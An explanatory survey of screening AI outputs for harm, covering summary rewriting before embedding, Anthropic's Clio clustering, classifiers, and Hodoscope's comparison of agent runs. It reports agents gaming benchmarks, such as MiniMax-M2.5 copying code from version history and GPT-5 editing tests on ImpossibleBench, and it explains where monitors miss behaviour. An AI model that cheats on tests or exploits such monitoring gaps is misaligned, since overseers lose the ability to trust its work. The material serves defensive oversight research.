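One of Clio's main facets is the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" A summary that answers it would miss the painkiller reply, because the danger was in the answer to a harmless request. Screening outputs requires a question about what the assistant wrote. Clio also has the model rate how concerning a conversation is from 1 to 5, which might catch the overdose, but then the model is judging the conversation directly rather than rewriting it for embedding.

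Some embedding models accept instructions, but this may not be enough to replace the rewriter. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed an embedding model to represent 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems so that they could be clustered by style of reasoning. The clusters still followed the content of the problems: time, money and counting objects. This fits the remark in *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings of writing style, that ordinary semantic embeddings are optimised to group documents by topic.

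*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. It proves that if each document is a mixture of topics and word order carries no information, averaging a document's word embeddings preserves its mixture of topics. Under these assumptions, the two painkiller replies would have almost the same embedding, since both are about medicine, meals and back pain. Modern embedding models take word order into account, so the result is only a rough guide to how they behave.

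The rewriter should produce text that is about the property of interest. When Jiang and colleagues searched a collection for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops instead of one that repeated itself. If a rewriter had first described the repetitive document as "The model repeats the same phrase endlessly", the search would probably have found it.

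*Answer is All You Need* (2024) builds this step into the embedding model. It treats the instruction as a question about the text and trains the model on about 200,000 examples to encode the expected answer. This might replace the rewriter for simple facets.

### Hodoscope's prompt

Under Hodoscope's prompt, the rewriter writes exactly two lines of about ten words each. The first describes what the agent did, and the second begins with "For" and gives the likely purpose.

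The prompt forbids naming libraries, files, functions or anything else specific to one project, and it forbids summarising the content of successful output. In one worked example, an agent prints some lines of cache-clearing code from a file in the web framework Django. The recommended summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic". The example of a bad summary mentions the cache clearing. Zhong and colleagues explain that rare nouns dominate the embeddings and create spurious clusters. They want two agents that do the same thing in different projects to get nearly identical summaries.

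For failed actions, the prompt suggests phrases such as "Failed to" or "Attempted to". These keep the summary accurate but change only one or two of its roughly twenty words, so the embedding may barely change. A screener that depends on whether an action succeeded should get that information in a separate field.

The purpose line is a guess, and it can make a suspicious action look innocent. For example, an agent that reads a project's history to copy the solution may appear to be investigating a bug. Leaving out file names can also hide that an agent edited the tests instead of the program, which is often cheating. The summary shows this only if the rewriter uses a general term such as "test file". Reviewers can check a summary against the raw action, which Hodoscope stores next to it.

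The same prompt would work badly on the painkiller reply. A summary that followed its rules might read "Recommended a daily dose of a painkiller / For relieving back pain", which fits the safe reply equally well. Whether a detail is distracting depends on the harm. File names usually are, but here the size of the dose is needed to tell the unsafe reply from the safe one.

To calibrate the prompt, Zhong and colleagues chose 19 agent actions, each with its result. They deliberately included similar actions in different codebases, such as reading lines from a file in Django and a file in SymPy, a mathematics library. They also included actions that did the same thing with different tools, and clearly different actions, such as running tests and backing up a file.

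They summarised and embedded all 19 actions and computed the cosine similarity of each of the 171 pairs. They then revised the prompt and repeated the process. When the actions are sorted by type, a good prompt produces high values in blocks along the diagonal of the similarity table and low values elsewhere.

None of the 19 actions involved cheating. Zhong and colleagues therefore did not fit the prompt to the misbehaviour that Hodoscope was meant to discover. But the calibration also could not show whether a cheating action stays apart from an honest one that looks much like it. An operator who screens for known harms can add such pairs, including the 4,000 mg and 400 mg replies, and compute

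margin = (lowest similarity within a type) − (highest similarity between types)

with harmful and harmless versions counted as different types. A positive margin means that one threshold separates all the types in the calibration set. The short summary in the table gives the two painkiller replies a similarity of 1, so its margin cannot be positive.

### Length

Clio's rewriter writes at most two sentences, while Freyaldenhoven had a language model write 500 words about the economy of each of 363 American metropolitan areas before clustering them. A longer text keeps more details, but each one has less influence on the embedding. Deng and colleagues found that embedding models generally handled numbers better with less text around them. For the painkiller reply, a short record of the dose and its danger is therefore probably better than a full paragraph that mentions both.

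Normalised texts should also have similar lengths, or the embeddings may partly reflect length. Clio's request summaries all begin with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". Shared wording like this probably raises the similarity of every pair of summaries, so an operator who changes the template should set the match threshold again.

### Model strength

Clio used a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, as its rewriter and a larger one to name the clusters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) explain in *CLIOPATRA* that such systems typically use a small model for the first step because it runs once per conversation, potentially millions of times. Hodoscope uses GPT-5.2 by default, but when Zhong and colleagues switched to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and to a different embedding model, finding known misbehaviour took about as little human review.

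Describing a routine coding action is fairly easy, but the painkiller record is harder because the rewriter has to supply the safe dose itself. A weak model could copy "4,000 mg" correctly and still leave the comparison with the safe dose blank or get it wrong. The operator should therefore choose a model that can fill in the hardest field in the record.

### Sampling temperature

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio's rewriter at a temperature of 0.2 and used 1.0 for naming clusters. A low temperature reduces random variation, and so can choosing among several outputs. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), which summarises clusters of posts, generates ten candidate summaries, embeds them all, and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the average. Unlike an averaged embedding, the result is a summary that a reviewer can read.

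Choosing the most central summary tends to favour details that most of the candidates share, so common details become more likely to be kept and rare ones less likely. If each of ten summaries independently has a 90% chance of mentioning the request for passwords, more than half will mention it 99.8% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this happens about 17% of the time. The method is therefore a poor way to keep a warning that the rewriter usually omits, and it needs ten rewriting calls for each output.

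### The user's request

Suppose the user had asked, "Can I take 4,000 mg a day?" and the chatbot had replied, "Yes, that's fine with food." The reply doesn't mention the medicine or the dose, so a rewriter that sees only the reply can't record the danger under any of the five instructions. Clio's rewriter avoids this problem by reading the whole conversation.

Including the request can also make a harmless reply look harmful. One example answer in Clio's prompt describes a user who asked how to make anthrax and was refused. Most of the words in such a summary come from the request, so its embedding may be close to that of a summary in which the assistant gave the instructions. A record can have one field for what the user asked and another for what the assistant provided, so that the screener can give more weight to the second.

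An operator can measure what the prompt adds by running the same screener with and without it. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* makes this comparison for raw text, classifying replies alone and then prompts and replies together.

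## How embedded summaries are screened

A screener can compare embeddings with labelled examples, sort many outputs into clusters for people to review, or look for behaviour more common in one group of outputs than in others. Labelled examples help only with harms the operator already knows about. Clustering and group comparison can reveal harms that nobody has labelled, but they need many outputs at once and people to interpret the results.

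### Linear classifiers

Logistic regression, a common kind of linear classifier, turns the weighted sum of an embedding's numbers into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − **w** · **v**))

where **v** is the embedding, **w** is the list of weights, and b is the value of **w** · **v** at which p is 0.5. Training looks for the weights that make the total loss on labelled examples as small as possible. A harmful example adds −ln(p) to the loss, and a harmless one adds −ln(1 − p). A harmful text with a score of 0.4 therefore adds 0.9, while one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes affect the weights most.

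A linear classifier needs 768 weights for an embedding of 768 numbers. If the operator has only a few hundred labelled examples, some weights will fit chance patterns in the sample. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) uses a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero in classifiers that work on a language model's internal states.

A simpler method averages the vectors of the harmful examples, does the same for the harmless ones, and assigns each new text to the nearer average. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, measure nearness with the Mahalanobis distance:

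d(**v**, **μ**) = √((**v** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**v** − **μ**))

Here **μ** is the average of a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that number's variance.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. Harmless texts average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 2). A new text at (3, 0.5) has an ordinary squared distance of 9.25 from the harmless average and 3.25 from the harmful one, so it looks harmful. Dividing each squared difference by its variance changes these distances to 3.25 and 9.25, so the text looks harmless. The first number varies so much within both classes that a high value is weak evidence of harm.

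If both classes share the same Σ, this method is also a linear classifier, with weights Σ⁻¹(**μ**_harmful − **μ**_harmless). It can therefore do some of what the rewriter does. If the first number in the example mostly reflected writing style, the classifier would have learned to discount style without any rewriting, as long as its training examples varied in style.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues apply the method to users' prompts, using vectors from several layers of the model that will answer them. They report *F1*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

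F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 averaged 90.2% over eight sets of prompts with the best of four base models and 86.0% with the worst. WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison, reached 88.9%. About 1,000 labelled prompts were enough to match guard models. The vectors come from inside models with seven or eight billion parameters, so a small embedding model given a two-line summary may not do as well.

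### Matching known cases

An operator with too few examples to train a classifier can store the embeddings of known harmful cases, **c**₁ to **c**ₙ, and score each new text by its closest match:

score(**v**) = max(cos(**v**, **c**₁), …, cos(**v**, **c**ₙ))

The screener flags the text if the score reaches the threshold. Adding a new case takes one embedding and no training, and the reviewer can see which case caused the flag.

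NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, uses a similar search on raw prompts. According to *OneShield* (2025), it embeds the prompt and finds its nearest neighbours among stored standard forms of user messages. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) notes that by default the toolkit evaluates each prompt without the conversation history. If a user spreads a request over several harmless-looking messages, the search may therefore find no match. A rewriter that summarised the whole conversation could put the request back together before the search.

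Nearest-case matching has no training step, so it can't learn that some directions in the embedding space reflect only style, and it treats every direction as equally important. Rewriting probably helps it more than it helps a well-trained classifier.

For the same reason, the stored cases have to go through the same rewriter, with the same instruction, as the new texts. A simple model shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a meaning part and a form part, which have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Raw emails share one form part, and summaries share another at right angles to it. A new summary of the fraudulent bank email then has these similarities:

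| Stored case | Meaning | Form | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a similar fraud | Same | Same | 1.0 |
| Raw text of a similar fraud | Same | Different | 0.5 |
| Summary of an unrelated drug sale | Unrelated | Same | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the new summary does not match the raw fraud email. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch it, but then every new summary, even one of a cake recipe, would match the drug sale. Real embeddings don't separate this cleanly, but differences in length and format should have a similar effect.

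Using two different instructions causes a similar mismatch even when both texts are summaries. If the operator had summarised the stored fraud case by asking what the assistant did, the stored text might be "Wrote an email that impersonates a bank". If the operator then summarised the new output by asking what could happen to the recipient, the new text might be "Customers could lose their savings". The two summaries describe different aspects of the same fraud and have few words in common.

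The operator should keep the raw text of every stored case to be able to regenerate the whole collection after any change to the instruction, the rewriter or the embedding model.

A larger collection of stored harmful cases catches more kinds of harm but also causes more false alarms. If a harmless text has a chance q of matching each stored case by accident, independently of the others, it matches at least one of n cases with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1 in 100,000, the false-positive rate is about 1% for 1,000 cases and 9.5% for 10,000. Stored cases often resemble each other, so the real rate should rise more slowly. The operator can also store harmless near-misses, such as genuine security notices from banks, and flag a text only if the closest stored case is harmful.

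### Classifying replies without a rewriter

Supervised screening also works on raw text. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) defines a classifier that takes the embedding of an output and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The classifier does not take the prompt as input, so that a cleverly worded prompt cannot influence the score.

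*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* takes a more unusual approach. It keeps a separate vector for every token and uses dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a technique that physicists and engineers use to predict how a system changes from one moment to the next. From a set of safe replies, it fits a matrix that predicts each token's vector from the one before. It fits a second matrix to unsafe replies. For a new reply, it computes

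ΔE = √(sum of squared errors of the unsafe matrix) − √(sum of squared errors of the safe matrix)

ΔE is low when the unsafe matrix predicts the reply better, and the classifier flags a reply when ΔE falls below a threshold. To include the user's request, the classifier fits another pair of matrices to prompts and adds their squared errors to the sums.

The table gives the F1 scores for two of the three embedding models.

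| Test set | Qwen3-Embed, replies only | Qwen3-Embed, with prompts | Llama-3, replies only | Llama-3, with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 72.9% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| Synthetic refusals | 81.8% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| BeaverTails | 80.0% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% |

Adding the prompt changed F1 by between −1.0 and +1.7 points. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but for each of Aegis and BeaverTails, F1 did not rise in one of these six pairs.

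Models trained for these datasets do better. The paper cites an F1 of up to 87.3% for a moderation model on BeaverTails. It gives 80.8% in one place and 86.8% in another for a guard trained on Aegis. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0 for small classifiers that use a language model's internal states.

These F1 scores are weak evidence of performance on real traffic, because harmful replies are common in the test sets. With Qwen3-Embed and prompts, the DMD-based classifier had an F1 of 80.0%, a recall of 78.3% and an accuracy of 78.4% on BeaverTails. These figures imply that about 55% of the test replies were harmful and that the classifier flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. A screener that flagged everything would have an F1 of 71% on the same data. At the same rates, if 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the classifier would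 flag 78 of them and about 21,000 harmless ones.

For replies of at least 150 tokens, F1 rises to 86.7%, which fits the paper's view that longer texts give the classifier more information. The same calculation suggests that the rise also reflects the share of harmful replies in this group, about 68%, which raises F1 by itself. The implied false-positive rate is about 36%.

On BeaverTails, the DMD-based classifier reached an F1 of 73.1% using only the prompts. A screener given the prompt as well as the reply may therefore learn partly to recognise harmful requests, and flag replies that refuse them. This is another reason to record the request and the answer in separate fields.

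### From facet to cluster in Clio

Clio sorts summaries without labelled examples. Ordinary code computes some facets of each conversation, such as the number of turns, and a language model produces the others. As Tamkin and colleagues explain, Clio then takes one written facet, such as the user's request, and embeds the text for each conversation as 768 numbers.

A standard method called *k-means* divides the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the assigning and moving until little changes. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total

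‖**v**₁ − **m**₁‖² + ‖**v**₂ − **m**₂‖² + … + ‖**v**ₙ − **m**ₙ‖²

where **m**ᵢ is the centre of the cluster that contains embedding **v**ᵢ.

Clio sorts larger datasets into more k-means clusters, sometimes many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because they could show how much coordinated activity can occur without appearing as a separate cluster. Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods but found that k-means works surprisingly well, even though conversations form a continuum without clear gaps. Some boundaries between clusters are therefore arbitrary, and k-means can split a single type of misuse between two neighbouring clusters.

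A larger model then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. It is told to prefer specific names, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites", to general ones, such as "Write erotic content".

Clio organises thousands of clusters by embedding their names and descriptions and grouping them into neighbourhoods of about 40. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category, and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats these steps until few enough categories remain. The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle.

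The clusters at the top of the hierarchy can be very general. In one example, a user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The lowest-level cluster covers technical guidance on language models, but the highest is titled "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A title that broad could easily hide a cluster of harmful requests, so reviewers looking for misuse need to check the lower levels.

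Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,904 cluster assignments by hand and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. They also tested the whole Clio process on invented conversations with known topics. It recovered the right topic for 94% of conversations on 20 ordinary topics, but only 84% on 18 harmful ones. The researchers attribute the difference partly to overlap between the harmful topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also affected the quality of the test conversations.

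### Misuse that Clio found

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it keeps small clusters that it would otherwise discard for privacy, and a few authorised employees can link the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of misuse found this way.

In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a screener that judged each one separately would have had no reason to flag any of them. But together the conversations formed a cluster large enough that employees examined the accounts, and they found a coordinated network producing spam.

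Another large cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts using the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In the third case, unusual traffic from several accounts led Anthropic to people who were reselling access to Claude without permission.

Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these operations used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed. This supports grouping conversations by meaning, but it doesn't show that the summaries were necessary. Grouping embeddings of the raw conversations might have revealed the same networks, especially the one whose accounts shared a prompt structure.

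Anthropic also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it then clustered conversations in which Claude did so. Before the American elections that year, a small model selected conversations related to politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Anthropic's rules forbid ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election-related activity it removed.

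Anthropic uses clusters to decide where to investigate and does not automatically enforce based on clusters alone. This rule makes sense given the 3% error rate. In a cluster of 1,000 accounts with one conversation each, about 30 might not belong, and some of the other 970 might belong to people with legitimate purposes. Designated employees therefore review the conversations before Anthropic acts.

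### Using clusters to find classifier errors

Clio can also help find another screener's errors. Tamkin and colleagues clustered 500,000 conversations and compared Claude's average concern rating for each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half of the variance in the other. Averaging over a cluster cancels many individual errors, so agreement on single conversations may be weaker.

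The disagreements between flags and concern ratings were more useful than the correlation. Some clusters had many flags but low concern ratings, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and statistics for monsters and characters in Dungeons & Dragons. CVs contain a lot of personal information, which may have made them look like attempts to track someone. The game statistics may have been flagged because they often mention weapons and damage.

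Other clusters had high concern ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. An operator could use clusters like these to choose new training examples for a classifier.

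Here the clusters only show where Claude's ratings differ from the classifiers' flags, and the embedding is not used to decide whether a conversation is harmful. On 200 conversations, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, so they are a good but imperfect guide. The comparison cannot reveal harms that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

### Later uses of Clio

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that Clio and other tools helped the company's staff find and ban several misusers, including an operator that had used Claude to run political influence networks for multiple clients. The other tools included classifiers and *hierarchical summarisation*, Anthropic's name for analysing summaries of individual interactions together. Anthropic uses Clio to look for patterns across many users and hierarchical summarisation to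 examine individual users in depth. Because Anthropic used these tools together, the cases don't show how much Clio contributed.

Anthropic has since opened the system to some outside researchers and, in August 2026, renamed it Anthropic Insights, according to an update to the page where Tamkin and colleagues presented it. In a pilot that began in February 2026, researchers wrote their own facet questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Anthropic says the system clusters written answers and counts numerical and multiple-choice ones. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* identifies the participants as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and groups at Stanford and Oxford, each with a sample of about 250,000 conversations.

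A safety screener could count the answers in fields that have a fixed set of options, such as "overdose" and "normal dose", and embed only the fields whose possible answers the operator can't list in advance.

### Why clustering misses single cases

Clustering is badly suited to finding one dangerous conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's basic limitations. The arithmetic of k-means shows why. Giving a group of m conversations its own centre, instead of leaving it in a cluster with n others, reduces the total squared distance by

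m × n / (m + n) × D²

where D is the distance between the averages of the two groups. For 200 spam conversations among 1,000 others at a distance of 0.5, the reduction is about 42. For a single conversation about making a weapon, at the much larger distance of 1, it is about 1. With a limited number of centres, k-means will usually separate the spam and leave the weapon conversation in whichever cluster is nearest.

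The naming step then makes a lone case even harder to see. If the cluster has 1,000 members, the 50 random summaries include the weapon conversation only 5% of the time. Even then, the prompt requires a name that fits most of the summaries. A linear classifier or a comparison with a stored case can flag a single conversation, because each one is scored separately.

### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

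Hodoscope looks for actions that are common in one group of agent runs and rarer in others. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing different tasks. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, explain that models are unlikely to all cheat in the same way, so comparing them should reveal cheating. A person then decides whether an unusual action is a problem. The developers prefer human judgment here because they found that AI monitors often accepted an agent's plausible excuses.

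After the rewriter reduces each action to two generic lines, Hodoscope embeds those lines and places each action on a two-dimensional map. It uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar actions close together. While drawing the map, Hodoscope adds slightly shifted copies of actions from the smaller groups so that large groups don't determine the layout, then removes the copies.

It next estimates how densely each group occupies each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every action, adds up the hills, and divides by the number of actions in the group, so large and small groups are comparable. Zhong and colleagues define the density difference for group g at point p as

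Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of f_h(p) over all other groups h) / (K − 1)

where f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point and K is the number of groups. The map shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue.

Suppose there are five models. In an area of routine file reading, all five have a density of 0.30, so the difference between any one model and the others is 0. In another area, one model has a density of 0.08 and the others have 0, so the difference for that model is 0.08. The second area stands out even though its actions are much less frequent.

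Reviewers can explore the map freely or follow Hodoscope's suggested order. For each group, the order starts with the action that has the largest density difference. To choose each later action, Hodoscope multiplies a weight based on each candidate's density difference by its distance to the nearest action already chosen, and picks the candidate with the highest product. This directs reviewers to other distinctive areas instead of showing them many examples of the same behaviour. Most actions in ordinary areas keep a small weight, so the order can eventually reach them.

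### What Hodoscope found

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to write it again. Its developers had left the project's version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found that a cluster of actions that searched this history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. Of that model's 940 actions, 163 matched the researchers' rule for exploiting the history.

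Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports what happened after the benchmark's operators removed the history and tested the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
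| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, whose score fell by more than half while its run time almost quadrupled. It is weaker for some of the others. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, so there were probably 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, while each of the others solved two fewer, a difference that can arise by chance between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster, which would be surprising if it had lost a shortcut.

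In a second test, Zhong and colleagues compared the actions of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 with those of four other models. iQuest-Coder-V1 had been able to see future fixes in the version history of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions (2.0%) used the command that lists this history, but they formed a visible cluster. Others had already reported the flaw, so the test shows that Hodoscope can recover a known problem. A language model that assessed one of these actions described it as "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it information about the exploit.

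The third investigation compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary tasks with its actions on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating. Several clusters of actions appeared only on the impossible tasks, including changes to the tests and special code written to satisfy them. In each of the three investigations, the researchers spent less than ten minutes and inspected at most 12 actions.

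Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would inspect, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's suggested order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Same, but using density within the group only | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Poor fit to the other groups' clusters (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

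Reviewing in Hodoscope's order took 6 to 23 times fewer inspections than reviewing in random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, looking at the densest areas of the cheating model's own map worked about as well as comparing groups. HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, did worse on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers had tuned it using the correct answers.

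These figures count only actions from the group in which the cheating occurred. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect would have to inspect the first few actions of each, which is still only a few dozen out of more than 18,000.

Examples found through clustering can also improve supervised screening. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to the instructions of language models that judged whole agent runs on ImpossibleBench. The chance that a judge scored a random cheating run above a random honest one rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini, possibly because the examples drew the stronger judge's attention away from other kinds of cheating. An operator could instead add the examples to a collection of known cases, where they can't distract a judge.

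### What group comparison misses

A behaviour that is equally common in every group has a density difference of zero. If half of the other models on Commit0 had searched the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5, the density difference for that behaviour would have been half as large as if none had. If all of them had, the comparison would not have revealed the cluster, though a reviewer might still have found it by looking at dense areas of the map.

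The choice of groups therefore determines what the method can find. For chatbot replies, an operator could compare a new version of a model with the old one, or one week's replies with the previous month's. If the new version began recommending ten times the safe dose of the painkiller, and the summaries recorded the overdose, those replies could form a distinctive cluster. If both versions made the mistake equally often, comparing them would not reveal it, so the operator would need to compare them with something else, such as replies from a different company's model.

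Screening can miss very rare behaviour here too. Zhong and colleagues point out that misbehaviour in a single agent run may not form a visible cluster. Many of the clusters that do stand out are harmless. For example, one model may prefer a different way of finding bugs.

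## What tests with and without rewriting show

Hodoscope's developers have published the closest test to safety screening that compares results with and without rewriting. Most of the other evidence comes from older work on classifiers for film reviews and news, where the rewriter repairs wording that someone deliberately damaged.

### Hodoscope without its summaries

Hodoscope normally reduces each agent action to two short lines before embedding it. Zhong and colleagues repeated their three tests, embedding the raw text of the actions instead and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They again counted how many actions a reviewer would inspect before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over ten runs.

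| Order of review | SWE-bench | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With summaries | 3 ± 1 | 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Without summaries | 31 ± 14 | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 |
| With summaries, weaker models | 4 ± 1 | 2 ± 2 | 2 |
| Random order | 29 ± 4 | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 |

On SWE-bench, Hodoscope without summaries was no better than random order. The first 20 actions in its suggested order contained 0.2 cases of cheating on average, compared with 1.3 with summaries and 0.7 in random order. This is probably because names specific to a project or tool dominate the raw embeddings, the same problem that motivated the rewriter's prompt.

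The other two differences are small and less certain. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 3, the mean on Commit0 has a standard error of about 1, so the increase from 1 to 3 is about two standard errors. The increase on ImpossibleBench is slightly less than two standard errors. Each run also uses a random half of the same actions, so the runs overlap and the real uncertainty is probably larger. On ImpossibleBench, a reviewer needed only 8 inspections instead of 91 even without summaries.

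All ten runs used the same summaries, so the standard deviations don't include any variation from rerunning the rewriter.

Zhong and colleagues calibrated the rewriter's prompt on harmless actions from ImpossibleBench and adjusted nothing for the other two benchmarks. The large gain on SWE-bench is therefore unlikely to come from fitting the prompt to that benchmark. But ImpossibleBench is built from SWE-bench tasks, so the prompt was calibrated on related material.

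Weaker models did about as well as the default ones. But the researchers replaced the rewriter and the embedding model at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each matters.

This experiment measures how easily a reviewer can discover cheating. It didn't test whether Hodoscope would still find a cheating action after it was reworded.

### Rewriting before text classification

Researchers have tested rewriting as a defence against programs that alter a text until a classifier mislabels it. The most common of these programs, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms that lower the classifier's score for the correct label. In one example, it changed "police chief" to "gendarmerie chief" and "fraud squad" to "deception battalion" in a news item about email scams. The classifier then labelled the item as world news instead of science.

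Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, remove adversarial changes to text with BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words. Their system hides some words at random, inserts a few extra blanks, and has BERT fill them all in. It does this ten times and averages the classifier's scores. When the TextFooler attack could choose from 12 replacements for each word, this defence raised the classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 20.4% to 81.5%.

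That comparison overstates the effect of rewriting because the researchers had also retrained the classifier. In a smaller test on 100 reviews, they used the ordinary classifier, and its accuracy under attack rose from 10% to 20% with one rewrite and to 72% with several. A single rewrite lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 94% to 87%, while averaging several kept it at 94%. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining several rewrites, which a pipeline with one summary per output does not do.

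*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes ATINTER, which uses a rewriter trained for the task. The researchers ran TextFooler on the training texts, then trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to restore the originals and leave unaltered texts alone. They did not change the classifier.

They tested the system with five attack programs, including one that introduces misspellings. The attack columns in the table are averages over all five.

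| Task | Unaltered texts, no rewriting | Unaltered texts, ATINTER | Under attack, no rewriting | Under attack, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4% | 92.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 84.2% | 84.3% | 25.5% | 32.9% |
| Logical relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 83.5% | 83.0% | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.9% | 94.7% | 46.6% | 67.6% |

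ATINTER barely lowered accuracy on ordinary text, but the classifier still got most attacked texts wrong on three of the four tasks. It worked best against TextFooler, the program that had produced its training examples, raising accuracy on news topics from 18.2% to 73.0%. Against BAE, which uses a language model to pick replacement words, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.5 points. This is discouraging for safety screening, because words chosen by a language model are probably closer to the fluent rewording that a chatbot produces.

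The size of the rewriter mattered much more here than in Hodoscope's test. On SST-2, average accuracy under attack was 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter version of T5 and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed above 92% with both. Recovering the original wording of a damaged sentence is evidently harder than describing what a command does.

A rewriter trained on one kind of text helped less on another. When Gupta and colleagues ran the news classifier's input through a rewriter trained on film reviews, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for the rewriter trained on news.

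### Purification with a large language model

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting, without any special training. On AG News, they report 81.3% accuracy against a version of TextFooler with 50 possible replacements per word. The same attack reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 19.4%, a figure they take from Li and colleagues.

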